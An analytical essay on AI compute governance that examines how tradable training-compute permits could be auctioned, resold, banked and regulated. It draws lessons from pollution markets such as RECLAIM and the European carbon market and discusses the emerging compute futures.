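Gensyn's *From Bundles to Time* argues that a market can sell computing in slices of time, without package auctions, if users can pause their work and resume it later. Gensyn builds a network for decentralised computing, so it has an interest in this view. The same reasoning applies to permits. A developer with 50 of the 60 permits it wants could start training, look for the other 10, and pause or finish early if it couldn't find them. Part of a block would still be worth something, because an unfinished model usually has some value. But pausing is expensive if it leaves hundreds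 of thousands of chips idle, and the owner of the last 10 permits could use that to demand a higher price.

### The exchange for computing time

Auctionomics and OneChronos announced their exchange for computing time in July 2025. They planned to use package auctions to arrange contracts that set a price in advance for computing delivered later. They also promised that participants would "eventually" be able to bid for computing together with electricity and energy storage.

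Package bids would be useful here because computing time varies so much. Salmon describes a bidder that wants an uninterrupted period but might accept a break at the right price. Another might prefer Nvidia's newer B200 chips but accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. In an ordinary market, the first bidder could buy Monday and Wednesday and then lose Tuesday to someone else.

Even defining the product was difficult. According to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, buyers tend to think in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, while sellers think in clusters of chips over periods of time. The designers settled on a standard building block, but Milgrom, who co-founded Auctionomics, wouldn't explain it. OneChronos also declined to name any companies that had signed up.

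A year after the announcement, the exchange was still waiting for approval from American regulators. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) reported in August that Kelly Littlepage, the head of OneChronos, expected the exchange to open that year. CME Group, a large futures exchange, planned to launch contracts based on the rental prices of H100s and B200s on 5 October, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that it postponed them and had also not yet received approval.

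Littlepage told Axios that computing fails every test of a commodity, because its units aren't interchangeable and nobody can store or transport them. A government could, however, make permits interchangeable by law and let companies bank them for later use. A permit auction would then need only the simplest kind of package bid, for a number of identical permits, and the regulator could run it without waiting for an exchange that handles every kind of chip.

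## When the highest bidder is not the best user

Even with free trading, small blocks and no attempt to manipulate the permit price, a market gives permits to whoever will pay the most. A developer's bid can include the profit it would protect by keeping permits from a rival, and it leaves out any harm the developer's models would do to the public. Either way, permits can end up with the wrong developer, and resale won't correct the mistake.

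### Buying permits to weaken rivals

A dominant buyer that cares only about the cost of its permits buys too few, to keep the price down. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, consider a dominant company that also competes with other permit users for customers. It may want permits to be expensive, because its rivals need them too. Hahn and Stavins explain that such a company tends to buy more permits, or sell fewer, than it would without this motive.

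Suppose A is again the only large trader in the three-developer example. Each permit it keeps from B and C now also lets it charge its customers $30 million more in total, because those customers have fewer good alternatives. This adds $30 million to A's marginal value and raises its final holding from 45 + s/4 permits to 60 + s/4, where s is the number it starts with. The table compares the two cases, with losses in millions of dollars.

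| A's initial permits | A's final permits, no exclusion | Value lost | A's final permits, with exclusion | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 169 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 55 | 19 | 70 | 75 |
| 90 | 67.5 | 42 | 82.5 | 380 |
| 120 | 75 | 169 | 90 | 675 |

When A starts with no permits, its desire to buy them cheaply and its desire to keep them from its rivals cancel out. When it starts with a large share, both motives lead it to hold on to permits. Hahn and Stavins describe the same pattern, but whether the motives cancel exactly depends on the $30 million figure. If that figure were $60 million, A would buy 75 permits after starting with none, and the waste would again be $169 million.

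The loss figures exclude the higher prices customers pay, because those only move money from customers to A. The figures are too low if some customers respond by using less AI. These losses are another reason to auction permits instead of giving a large developer most of them free.

### An auction whose loser cares who wins

A developer can keep a rival out without influencing the permit price. Suppose an established developer, A, and a newcomer, B, bid for a single block of permits at a government auction. The block is worth $30 million to A and $60 million to B. But B's model would take business from A and cost it $50 million in profit, while A's model would do B no harm.

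A will pay up to $80 million: $30 million to use the block and $50 million to keep it from B. If the bidding rises gradually, B drops out at $60 million and A wins. A pays twice what using the block is worth to it, but is still $20 million better off than if B had won.

Resale does not undo this. The developers' joint profit is $30 million if A has the block and $10 million if B has it, so there is no price at which both would agree to transfer it to B. If the government had given the block to B, A would have bought it for between $60 million and $80 million. The final allocation doesn't depend on the initial one, which is the standard result.

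Customers may lose, though. Part of A's $50 million loss would come from cutting its prices or losing customers to a better product. If customers would gain $45 million more from B's model than from A's, B's run is worth $55 million to society, compared with $30 million for A's. B's run is better for society whenever customers' extra gain from it exceeds $20 million. But customers are numerous and scattered, and they don't bid for permits.

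Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how a seller could profit from such fears. Their opening case is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but they paid Ukraine not to sell them because they feared that another country would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them.

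The model starts with the case in which everyone knows what the object is worth to each bidder and how much harm each would do to the others. The seller earns the most by threatening to sell to a bidder's most feared rival if that bidder stays away. In the example, the government could tell A that B will get the block unless A pays $80 million, and A could do no better than to pay. If the object is worth less to each possible buyer than the harm that buyer would do to the others, the seller does best to keep the object and collect money from all of them.

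With full information, this procedure maximises the bidders' joint profit. When bidders know their own values and the harm they would cause but the seller does not, Jehiel and colleagues find that the procedure may lead to a sale too often or too rarely. It also depends on the seller carrying out its threats. A government would find it hard to defend giving permits to one company because another feared that company.

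High revenue is therefore a poor sign that permits went to the right users. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, point out that a monopolist earns more than several competitors would combined, because it can charge customers more. A government that auctions a monopoly can raise more money while leaving the public worse off.

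### How auction rules can help incumbents

Letting bidders choose how many permits to buy can also concentrate a market. Jehiel and Moldovanu give an example, inspired by Germany's auction of mobile telephone licences, with four blocks on sale and five companies that may each buy one or two. Suppose a company earns $100 million if it has two blocks and one competitor, and $40 million if it has one block and two competitors. A second block is worth $60 million to a company that has one, because it adds capacity and keeps a third company out. The third company would pay only $40 million for that block. Two companies therefore buy all four blocks, at $40 million per block.

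The government could instead sell three licences of fixed sizes, one large and two small. That would guarantee three competitors, but it could waste capacity if large companies make better use of the blocks. The right choice depends on whether customers gain more from extra competition or from better services, and the government can't learn that from bids alone.

When there are several established developers, each would like another to pay for keeping a newcomer out. Suppose a newcomer would pay $60 million for a block, and its model would cost each of two incumbents $80 million. Neither incumbent has any use for the block itself. If one incumbent buys it for $60 million and leaves it idle, the other gets the same protection free. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that at least one incumbent may therefore stay away from the auction, hoping the other will pay. If both take part and each sometimes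 declines to outbid the newcomer, the newcomer sometimes wins.

Selling two blocks of permits could make it easier for incumbents to exclude entrants, because each incumbent can buy one block and pay its share. A government that divided its permits into more lots to help small companies might instead help the incumbents cooperate.

### Resale when a sale hurts a third company

In the example of A and B, everyone whose profit is at stake takes part in the deal. *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) studies what happens when a sale can hurt companies outside it. In the model, one indivisible good can be resold until a distant deadline, when its owner has to use it. Everyone knows all the values and harms. At each stage the owner can make an offer to any group of companies, but no company can make a binding promise about what it will do later, including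 a promise not to resell.

They proved that the first owner's identity doesn't affect who finally uses the good. But unless every company can veto every transfer, the final user isn't necessarily the one that maximises the companies' joint profit. The final allocation can therefore be independent of the first without being efficient, whereas in the standard result it is both.

Their example has four companies. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars.

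| Final user | Its own gain | Harm to the other three | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Company 2 | 10.1 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Company 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Company 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Company 1 is the best user, but Company 2 always ends up with the good if there is enough time to trade. Suppose Company 1 owns it and has one last chance to sell. If it sells to Company 2, the two of them gain $2.6 million together, after subtracting the $1 million of harm to Company 1. Companies 3 and 4 lose $3 million between them, but they have no reason to pay Company 1 to keep the good. If Company 1 used its last offer to ask them for money, they could refuse, and it would have no time left to sell to Company 2. It would then have to use the good itself, which is what they want. Company 1 therefore sells to Company 2.

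A yearly training permit would have a similar deadline, and AI developers would often have a stake in sales between their competitors. Real developers don't know one another's values as precisely as the model assumes, and the model covers only one block. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that Gomes and Jehiel (2005) later reached similar conclusions for a setting where there are several goods, there is no deadline, and companies other than the owner can propose deals.

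Giving every developer a veto would solve the problem in the model. In practice, it would let established developers block sales to newcomers or charge for their consent, and customers still wouldn't have a say. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that when harms like these are large, a government may do better to aim for a good initial allocation and then restrict resale.

### What competition law can do

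Competition authorities can punish a developer that pays a rival to stay out of the market. But a developer can achieve the same effect by outbidding the rival for permits, which looks like ordinary business.

An authority could require companies to use the permits they buy. That would stop an incumbent from leaving a block idle, but it wouldn't stop A, which has a $30 million training run planned. The authority also couldn't easily forbid A from bidding more than the block's value for its own use. A could claim that its run was worth $80 million, and to disprove this the authority would have to forecast the profits of a model that doesn't exist yet.

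A discount for newcomers would help B more directly. With 30% off, B could bid up to about $86 million, win at $80 million and pay $56 million. But A would then be willing to pay B up to $80 million for the block, and B would sell for anything above the $60 million it could earn by using it. A discount therefore works only if the government also restricts resale.

Even a well-informed authority might not know which developer should have the block. If customers gained only $10 million more from B's model, total value would be $20 million with B and $30 million with A, so helping B would reduce total value. Competition law is better suited to clear cases, such as an incumbent that repeatedly buys permits and doesn't use them, than to deciding who should win each auction.

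### Unequal harm from equal amounts of compute

Trading permits one for one assumes that every unit does equal harm. Calero Forero objects that a FLOP used for research at a leading AI company is not interchangeable with one used at a start-up. He also warns that the companies willing to pay most may pose the highest risk, especially if the main danger is that they will use AI to speed up AI research. Trading would then move permits towards the most dangerous uses.

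Harm per FLOP also changes over time. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 60 permits to train this year would take 20 next year and about 7 the year after. A fixed FLOP cap would therefore allow more capable models every year.

In the three-developer example, suppose each developer uses its permits to train one model. If each starts with 40 permits, trading adds $400 million in value to the developers but also raises the largest run from 40 permits to 60. If danger comes mainly from the most capable model, trading increases the danger without increasing total compute.

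To compare remedies, suppose a run that uses q permits does expected harm of 0.5q² million dollars to the public, so that doubling the permits quadruples the harm. This formula is invented, and nobody knows the real relationship. Total expected harm is $2.4 billion with 40 permits each and $2.8 billion after trading. That $400 million increase cancels the whole gain from trading.

### A ceiling on each run

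The simplest remedy is to let developers trade permits but limit every run to 50 permits. A then uses 50, B uses 45 and C uses 25. The permit price falls from $40 million to $35 million because A can't use the last 10 permits it would otherwise use. Compared with unrestricted trading, the developers lose $75 million and harm falls by $225 million.

The regulator doesn't need to choose the ceiling precisely. In this example, no single ceiling does better than 50, but any between 45 and 55 leaves developers and the public at least $110 million better off than unrestricted trading.

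A ceiling on the size of training runs suits harm that rises suddenly above some size. Calero Forero argues that hard caps are the better tool for risks like this, and taxes for harm that grows smoothly. He treats a ceiling on training runs as a backstop to a limit on all research compute, partly because a company would find it harder to disguise a huge training run as something else. A company could still stop at the ceiling and continue training the same model under a new name, so the regulator would have to count the compute used by earlier versions.

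In the example, the ceiling also makes the developers more alike in compute, because B and C take the permits that A can't use. Calero Forero notes that caps that bind only the leaders let other companies catch up, which makes some risks worse. Plan A aims to let other companies catch up. In Astral Codex Ten's account, all companies train under a common ceiling that rises gradually, and by 2035 about ten have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. That would prevent one company from gaining a runaway lead, but more companies could build a dangerous model if the ceiling were too high.

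### Trading ratios

Regulators have faced unequal harm before, with pollutants that don't mix evenly in the air. If a ton of smoke from one factory does twice as much damage in a nearby city as a ton from another, the rules can require the first factory to use two permits for every ton. Dolšak (2024) argues more generally that environmental policy has to fit a resource's physical characteristics and how people use it, and that permit markets have not always succeeded.

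Suppose the regulator decides that A's training is 1.5 times as harmful as B's or C's. A must surrender 1.5 permits for every 10^25 FLOP, and the cap stays at 120 permits. The permit price is still $40 million, but A now pays $60 million for each unit of training. A still surrenders 60 permits, but they cover only 40 units. B and C still use 40 and 20 units, so total training falls from 120 units to 100. With ratios like this, total FLOP depends on who does the training as well as on the number of permits.

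When the ratio applies also matters. If it applies only to permits A buys from others, the initial allocation affects the outcome. If A, B and C started with 40 permits each, A would use about 47. If the government gave A 60, B 40 and C 20, A would use all 60, since it wouldn't need to buy any. If the ratio instead applies when A surrenders its permits, A uses 40 units under either allocation, because every unit has the same opportunity cost wherever the permits came from.

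A factory usually stays in one place, and scientists can measure where its smoke goes. But a developer's risk can change with each new model, so a fixed ratio for each company would soon be out of date.

### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph's proposal would adjust the ratios as developers changed. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier for each developer, and one with stronger safeguards and less risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same training. He sees this as a way to make safety work save a company money.

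In the example, the best division of 120 units of training is 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. The regulator can achieve this by setting multipliers of 1.25, 1 and 0.75 and issuing 125 permits, which sell for $40 million each. The table compares the results with those of the other rules, in millions of dollars. In the last row, the regulator mistakenly gives A a multiplier of 1.

| Rule | Units used by A, B and C | Value to developers | Harm to the public | Value minus harm |
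|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 each, no trade | 40, 40, 40 | 7,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Unrestricted trade | 60, 40, 20 | 7,600 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| Trade with a ceiling of 50 per run | 50, 45, 25 | 7,525 | 2,575 | 4,950 |
| Trade with ideal multipliers | 50, 40, 30 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Trade with A's multiplier too low | 61, 41, 31 | 8,049 | 3,171 | 4,878 |

Ideal multipliers beat the ceiling by only $50 million. One mistake loses more than that and also lets total training rise to about 133 units, 13 more than the regulator intended. The ceiling does almost as well as ideal multipliers here because harm depends only on the size of the run. If two runs of the same size could differ greatly in risk, perhaps because one developer guards its model against theft and the other doesn't, a ceiling would treat them alike and multipliers would have a larger advantage.

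### Who would measure the risk

Christoph doesn't specify who would appoint or pay the independent evaluators. If developers could choose their own, they would favour lenient ones. If a government agency did the evaluations, it would need staff who understood the latest models, and many of those people work for the developers.

In the example with a multiplier of 1.5, cutting A's multiplier to 1 would let it train with 60 units instead of 40 for the same $2.4 billion of permits and raise its profit by $1 billion. A would therefore be willing to spend up to $1 billion to lower the multiplier. It could spend the money on real safeguards, but also on tuning its model to pass the tests, submitting a weaker version or lobbying the agency. A could also gain from a higher multiplier for B, and might present its commercial fear of B's model as concern for the public.

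Timing is another problem. A developer needs to know before a training run starts how many permits it will require, but evaluators can't test the model until at least part of the training is done. The regulator could base the multiplier on the developer's previous model, but that model might be much less dangerous than the new one. Or it could set the multiplier after testing, but the developer might then find that it needed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of extra permits.

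Calero Forero raises a deeper difficulty, which is that experts disagree about what the main risks from AI are and what protection would be enough. He suggests that a general slowdown might be easier to agree on than a definition of safe training. Setting a multiplier would mean reducing this disagreement to a single number that affects what companies pay. His own proposal also requires some of these judgements, because it would give safer companies higher caps.

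Companies can also manipulate the amount of compute that the multiplier applies to. Calero Forero suggests checking research compute by subtracting the compute a company uses to serve customers from the total it owns, but a dishonest company could report research compute as compute used to serve customers.

Christoph compares the multipliers with rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, where regulators face similar problems of measurement, gaming and enforcement. But because borrowers default every year, bank regulators can check the risk weights they assign to assets against actual losses and correct them. An AI regulator trying to prevent a rare catastrophe would have few losses to learn from, and couldn't wait for a catastrophe to show that a multiplier was too low.

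### Rough permits or fixed quotas

Christoph replies to such problems that imperfect pricing is still better than no pricing. Whether this is true of a uniform permit depends partly on the quotas that would replace it. Compared with equal quotas of 40, unrestricted trade in the example gains developers $400 million and does $400 million more harm. Trade would produce a net gain of $200 million if harm grew half as fast, and a net loss of $400 million if it grew twice as fast.

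But a government that set fixed quotas might not make them equal. If it based them on past use and gave A 90 permits, B 20 and C 10, the largest run would use 90 permits, the permits would be worth $6.9 billion to the developers, and the harm would be $4.3 billion. Letting the developers trade would shrink the largest run to 60 permits, raise the permits' value by $700 million and cut the harm by $1.5 billion. A would sell its last 30 permits because they are worth more to B and C, so the harm would fall even though none of the three cares about it.

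## Rules for reselling, banking and holding permits

A government that lets developers trade permits still has to decide how long a permit lasts, how many one company may own, who else may buy them and what traders must disclose. Some of these rules can correct the failures of resale. But most come from pollution markets, where a power station needs permits every day, whereas an AI developer may need a hundred permits in one autumn and hardly any for the rest of the year.

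### Permits that expire

If each permit is valid for only one year, no year's total can exceed that year's cap. But the price becomes unstable near the deadline. If companies have more permits than they need, the leftover ones are worth almost nothing. If they have too few, those still short will pay anything up to the penalty.

In the European carbon market's trial period, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued too many permits, and companies could not carry the surplus into 2008. A permit cost about €30 in April 2006. The price roughly halved within days when the first audited emissions figures revealed the surplus, and by the end of 2007 it was a few cents. Permits for 2008 were then selling for more than €20, although both kinds covered one tonne of carbon dioxide.

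Since 2008, companies have been able to save permits for later use. By the end of 2012 they had built up a surplus of nearly two billion, about a year's supply, but a permit still cost more than €6 because companies could use it in later years. Banking keeps the price from falling to zero on an arbitrary expiry date, though it doesn't fix a cap that is too high.

RECLAIM, the nitrogen oxide market around Los Angeles, ran short of permits. Its permits lasted 12 months and companies could not bank them, as Wyman notes in *RECLAIM*, a set of slides on the market's lessons. From 1994 to 1999, emissions stayed below the total allocation and a permit for one ton cost between $1,500 and $3,000. But in the summer of 2000, power plants ran harder to meet demand in California's newly deregulated electricity market, and some restarted old boilers that had no pollution controls.

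According to the *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) by South Coast AQMD, the local regulator, the average price of permits for the year 2000 rose from $4,284 a ton in 1999 to more than $45,000 in 2000. Power producers made 67% of the priced purchases of permits expiring in December 2000, although they had received about 14% of the year's allocation. (Montero's figure of nearly 25% may cover a different period.) Many other plants had relied on cheap permits and put off installing pollution controls, which take time to build, so they couldn't cut emissions quickly when the price rose.

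Banking would probably have made the spike smaller. Companies would have had permits left over from the 1990s, and the expectation of a later shortage would have raised early prices and given them a reason to install controls sooner. But in the first two years, total permits exceeded actual emissions by roughly 40–60%. If companies had saved all the unused permits, they could have polluted well above the cap for years.

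*An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), draws on interviews with more than 20 people involved in the market, who disagreed about whether banking suited it. The shortage may also not explain the whole price rise, because Kolstad and Wolak found evidence that electricity generators had a use for high permit prices.

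### Storing permits but not chip time

A developer can keep a permit for years but loses any chip time it doesn't use, and it needs both at the same time. Suppose developer A buys 60 permits at $40 million each for a run in October, but its new data centre doesn't open until February. If A can save the permits, it loses only time. If they expire in December, A has to sell them late in the year, when other developers may have finished training, or lose the $2.4 billion it paid.

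Having the chips before the permits is expensive too. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days. At a hypothetical rent of $3 an hour for each chip, a developer still looking for its last permits would pay about $21 million a day for idle hardware. Saved permits protect the developer against this expense, and against a seller who could charge more because they know how urgently it needs permits.

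Banking also helps in a market with few developers. A company can collect the permits for a large run over several years instead of obtaining them all at once. Small holders can also wait to sell, which, as Liski and Montero argue, makes it harder for a large buyer to keep the price down.

Banking also lets developers move permits to the years when they are worth the most. In the three-developer example, suppose each permit is worth $30 million more to every developer in the second year. Without banking, they use 120 permits each year, and the price rises from $40 million to $70 million. With banking, and ignoring interest, they save 45 permits from the first year, and the price is $55 million in both years. The developers gain $675 million in total from banking.

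However, A's largest run grows from 60 permits to 75. If a run that uses q permits causes expected harm of 0.5q² million dollars, as in the earlier example, total harm over the two years also rises by $675 million, which cancels the gain. This calculation assumes a permit causes the same harm in both years, which is too optimistic if training methods are improving.

### What a saved permit can do two years later

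If developers save every permit for two years under a cap of 120 a year, they can use 360 in the third. If the compute needed for a given result also falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Barnett cites, a permit used in the third year achieves as much as nine used in the first. The 360 permits would then achieve as much as 3,240 would have in the first year.

That rate is plausible but uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, one permit kept for two years would cover a model that would have needed eight permits at the start. The paper's margin of error, from 5 to 14 months, puts that number anywhere from about 3 to 28. Its data end in 2023, so the current rate could be different.

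Suppose A has 60 permits a year, saves them for two years, and trains one model with all 180 in the third. Without banking, it would have to wait until the fourth year, when 60 permits would be enough to train an equally capable model. Banking therefore brings A's most capable model forward by a year. If A also bought everyone else's saved permits and used all 360 on one run, it would be more than a year and a half ahead of what 60 permits a year would allow.

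A government that caps compute to limit electricity use might not mind this, since the total over three years is still 360 permits. But it could defeat the purpose of the cap if the government wants to slow the most advanced models.

If A saved its permits, it would train nothing for two years and lose customers to competitors. Better algorithms would not necessarily make saving worthwhile. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, where an AI model's error is x^(−k), a ninefold gain in efficiency multiplies the marginal value of a permit by 9^(−k). If k is 0.05, the value falls by about 10%, because there is less error left to remove. Developers would be more likely to save if they expected demand to grow, or if the first company to train a much more capable model stood to win most of the market. A single developer trying to be first could be enough to defeat the cap.

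The table compares some ways to limit savings, assuming a cap of 120 and threefold progress each year.

| Banking rule | Most permits' worth of training in the third year | Equivalent in first-year permits |
|---|---|---|
| No banking | 120 | 1,080 |
| Savings limited to 20% of a year's permits | 144 | 1,296 |
| A saved permit covers a third as many FLOP each year | 173 | 1,560 |
| Half the permits run from January, half from July | 180 | 1,620 |
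| Unlimited banking | 360 | 3,240 |

Overlapping permit periods are more practical than shrinking each saved permit at the rate of algorithmic progress. Shrinking looks like the most exact remedy, but a holder would then save permits only if it expected the price to triple within a year. RECLAIM's two staggered cycles let companies trade for permits with a later expiry date. A similar design would help a developer whose data centre opened a few months late, without letting it build up a large stockpile.

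A limit on the compute used in each training run could make even unlimited banking safer, because A could not use all its saved permits to train one model. But the government would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

### Borrowing from next year

Borrowing lets a developer use next year's permits now. It helps when a training run turns out larger than planned, and it can prevent a price spike like RECLAIM's. The European market long allowed a limited form of borrowing, because companies received each year's permits in February but didn't have to surrender permits for the previous year's emissions until April.

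For a cap on AI, borrowing is riskier than banking. If developers could borrow two years ahead, they could use 360 permits in the first year, before safety researchers had any extra time. They would then owe permits they no longer had, which would give them a reason to spend the next two years lobbying for a looser cap. If a developer went bankrupt, nobody would return the permits it owed. Letting developers borrow a few permits for a few weeks, perhaps returning 1.2 for each one used, would cover an honest miscalculation with much less risk.

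### Price floors, ceilings and reserves

A government can also control the price directly. California sets a minimum price at its carbon auctions, which rises each year by 5% plus inflation. This protects companies that invest in cutting emissions from a price collapse like Europe's. The minimum can leave permits unsold, but a government that wanted less AI training would have little reason to object.

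A price ceiling protects buyers, but the government can guarantee it only by issuing extra permits. In the example of growing demand, the second-year price is $70 million if nobody has saved permits. If the government promises to sell developers as many permits as they want at $50 million each, developers will use 180, which is 50% above the cap. The policy then becomes a tax of $50 million on each unit of training.

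A reserve keeps the cap intact but does less to limit the price. Suppose the government holds back 20 of the 120 permits and sells them only if the price reaches $50 million. With high demand and only 100 permits on sale, the price would be about $77 million. Selling the other 20 would lower it to $70 million, the same as without a reserve, and the government would then have none left to sell. A reserve is therefore best suited to small surprises in demand.

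RECLAIM had a price trigger of $15,000 a ton, but reaching it only obliged the executive officer of the regulator, South Coast AQMD, to propose changes. By the time the agency published its analysis in January 2001, the average price was three times the trigger. Its staff had considered an emergency price cap but instead recommended temporarily moving large power plants out of the market and charging them a fee for emissions above their allocations, which amounts to a price ceiling for those plants alone.

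The board adopted this plan in May 2001 and prices fell. The electricity crisis was also ending and plants were installing controls, so it is unclear how much of the fall the plan caused. The board's delay is better evidence than the price fall that a market needs an automatic response, agreed before prices rise.

Since 2019, Europe's carbon trading system has had a reserve that automatically takes permits off the market when companies have saved too many. A compute regulator could similarly issue one permit fewer for every two that developers had saved. This would slow the growth of a stockpile while still letting developers bank permits.

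### Limits on buying and owning permits

Limits on buying and holding permits are meant to stop one company from cornering the market to raise the price or keep permits from rivals. California limits both purchases and holdings. Under the rules in force in 2025, a company with emissions to cover could buy at most 25% of the permits in an auction, and any other bidder at most 4%. Related companies shared a single limit.

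California's holding limit is much tighter. It equals 10% of the first 25 million permits in the annual budget plus 2.5% of the rest. For a budget of 300 million, that is about 9.4 million permits, or 3%. The effect of these limits is hard to judge, because with hundreds of companies taking part, the market would have been difficult to corner anyway.

The same percentages would seriously damage a market with a few AI developers. If A, B and C could each buy only 25% of the 120 permits, at least 30 would go unsold, and the rest would be worth at most $5,850 million to them, compared with $7,600 million under efficient trading. Under a cap of 1,000 permits, a 3% holding limit would let a developer own only 30, less than a third of what it needs for a run of 10^27 FLOP. A higher limit would do less damage, but a limit high enough to allow the largest legitimate run might also let one company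 buy most of the supply.

California partly solves this by not counting some permits toward the holding limit if a company moves them into an account where it can only surrender them. A compute regulator could let a developer exceed its limit if it put the extra permits in such an account. The developer then couldn't corner the market and resell at a high price. But it could still put permits there to keep them from a competitor, so the regulator would also need to check that the developer had enough chips to use them.

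### Use it or lose it

Requiring companies to use their permits addresses hoarding more directly, but it can lead to wasteful use, as it did at European airports. Under European rules, an airline normally has to use a take-off or landing slot at least 80% of the time to keep it for the next season. When passenger numbers collapsed in early 2020, airlines flew some nearly empty planes to keep their slots, until the European Union suspended the rule.

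The Union later restored the rule with a threshold of 50% for the winter of 2021–22. Lufthansa claimed that it would have to make 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter. The airline wanted a looser rule, so it had a reason to give a high figure, and the European Commission replied that the rules didn't oblige anyone to fly empty planes. But an airline does have an incentive to fly one when keeping the slot is worth more than the flight costs.

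A developer can use a permit only once, unlike a slot, so this rule would have to apply to next year's free allocation. Suppose A receives 60 free permits, needs only 40, and will lose next year's allocation unless it uses 80%, or 48. It could use eight more on a worthless run to protect next year's permits, worth $2.4 billion. The rule would then increase training under a cap meant to slow AI, and the public would have been better off if A had left those eight permits unused.

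The government could instead require holders to either use their permits or offer them for sale. This would still make hoarding difficult, but would give nobody a reason to train a useless model.

### Approving trades and admitting outsiders

A regulator might want to approve each sale, in case the buyer is reckless or the sale would reduce competition. But paperwork stifled trade on the Fox River, and delays could cost AI developers far more than they cost firms there. In the earlier example, if a buyer's 290,000 chips stood idle for a month awaiting approval, the rent alone would be about $630 million.

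The regulator could avoid most of that cost by vetting buyers once a year and letting approved companies trade freely. It would still record each transfer so that nobody could sell the same permit twice. The EPA suggested giving RECLAIM permits serial numbers to make them easier to track, and doing the same for compute permits from the start would be cheap. Approving individual trades would make sense only for unusually large purchases, where the risk of a huge training run or a monopoly is greatest.

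The government must also decide whether banks, investment funds and other companies that don't train models may buy permits. These outsiders can buy when developers have a temporary surplus and sell when developers need more, and their trades help establish a price. Small outsiders who are willing to hold permits patiently can also limit a large buyer's market power.

Outsiders can do harm as well, by misjudging what a developer will pay or by holding out for a higher price on the last permits of a block. The government could let outsiders own permits but require them to sell by September, well before the permits expire. This would lose some of the benefit of having patient holders, but no developer would have to bargain with an outsider in December.

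### Published prices and a common auction

Private deals make it hard for a developer to know whether an offer is fair. After the price spike in RECLAIM, South Coast AQMD's staff recommended faster and better reporting of trades. The EPA agreed that companies needed more information about the market, but found that information didn't always change what companies did. South Coast AQMD had warned that emissions would soon catch up with the number of permits, and most companies still failed to act in time. The EPA thought that more definite forecasts of a shortage might have worked better.

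With fewer than ten developers, publishing every trade could also reveal their plans. Competitors who saw a purchase of 100 permits in August would know that someone was about to start a huge run, and could probably guess who. If developers had secretly agreed to keep prices low, they could use the reports to check that nobody was breaking the agreement. A regulator could instead publish each week's average price and total number of permits sold, without names. If there was only one trade in a week, the regulator could wait for more trades before publishing.

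Requiring companies to resell some of their permits through a common auction would produce a public price without revealing who bought what. South Coast AQMD considered taking back a percentage of companies' permits and selling them in a general auction, but its staff didn't recommend it. The American sulphur dioxide market had such an auction from its early years. The government withheld about 2.8% of the permits, sold them each year and passed the money to the companies that would otherwise have received the permits.

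For compute, the government could hold an auction every three months and require developers to offer all permits that they had not assigned to a registered run. Developers could bid to buy some back, as in a consignment auction. In the original example, C would offer its 20 spare permits in the same auction where A was looking for them, and neither could delay the sale by bluffing about a private price. If A needed a whole block, it could make a package bid.

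Developers might register runs they didn't intend to carry out, to keep permits from being sold. The regulator could discourage this by cancelling the permits for any run that didn't start within a few months, unless the developer showed that its chips had arrived late. The rule would also make it more expensive for developers to change their plans, so quarterly auctions work best when developers have some freedom to bank permits.

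### Futures on chip rents are not permits

A futures market for computing began to develop during 2026, but it covers the price of renting chips, not the right to train models. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms of the postponed H100 and B200 contracts. Each covers 730 chip-hours, or about a month's use of one chip. CME planned to list contracts for each of the next 36 months and settle them in cash, so buyers would receive no computing time.

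The American contracts were still waiting for approval in early December. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, set out its concerns in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Most compute is traded privately, prices vary between providers and regions, and a few dominant companies might be able to manipulate the price on which the contracts depend.

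Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses by 29 October. Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that CME's chief executive complained about the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

Trading has begun in Europe. Compute Desk (2026), which supplies the price indexes, announced on 3 December that futures on the rental prices of four Nvidia chips were available on a trading venue regulated in Cyprus. Only professional traders admitted as members can use it. Perpetuals.com (2026), which supplies the venue's technology, says the American review period for CME's contracts ends on 8 January 2027. Neither company gives trading volumes, so it is too early to say whether developers will use the market.

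The quality of the price indexes is also uncertain. Compute Desk says its indexes are based on verified private transactions, while according to its partner's release, they also use prices published by smaller cloud companies. Semafor notes that two other index providers, Silicon Data and Ornn, can't see the largest companies' private contracts.

Don Wilson, whose trading firm has invested in Silicon Data, says the company's indexes are hard to manipulate (Kutler 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*). He considers it an advantage that they don't rely on a few very large cloud providers. But if a developer rents from one of those providers, its costs may rise when the index doesn't.

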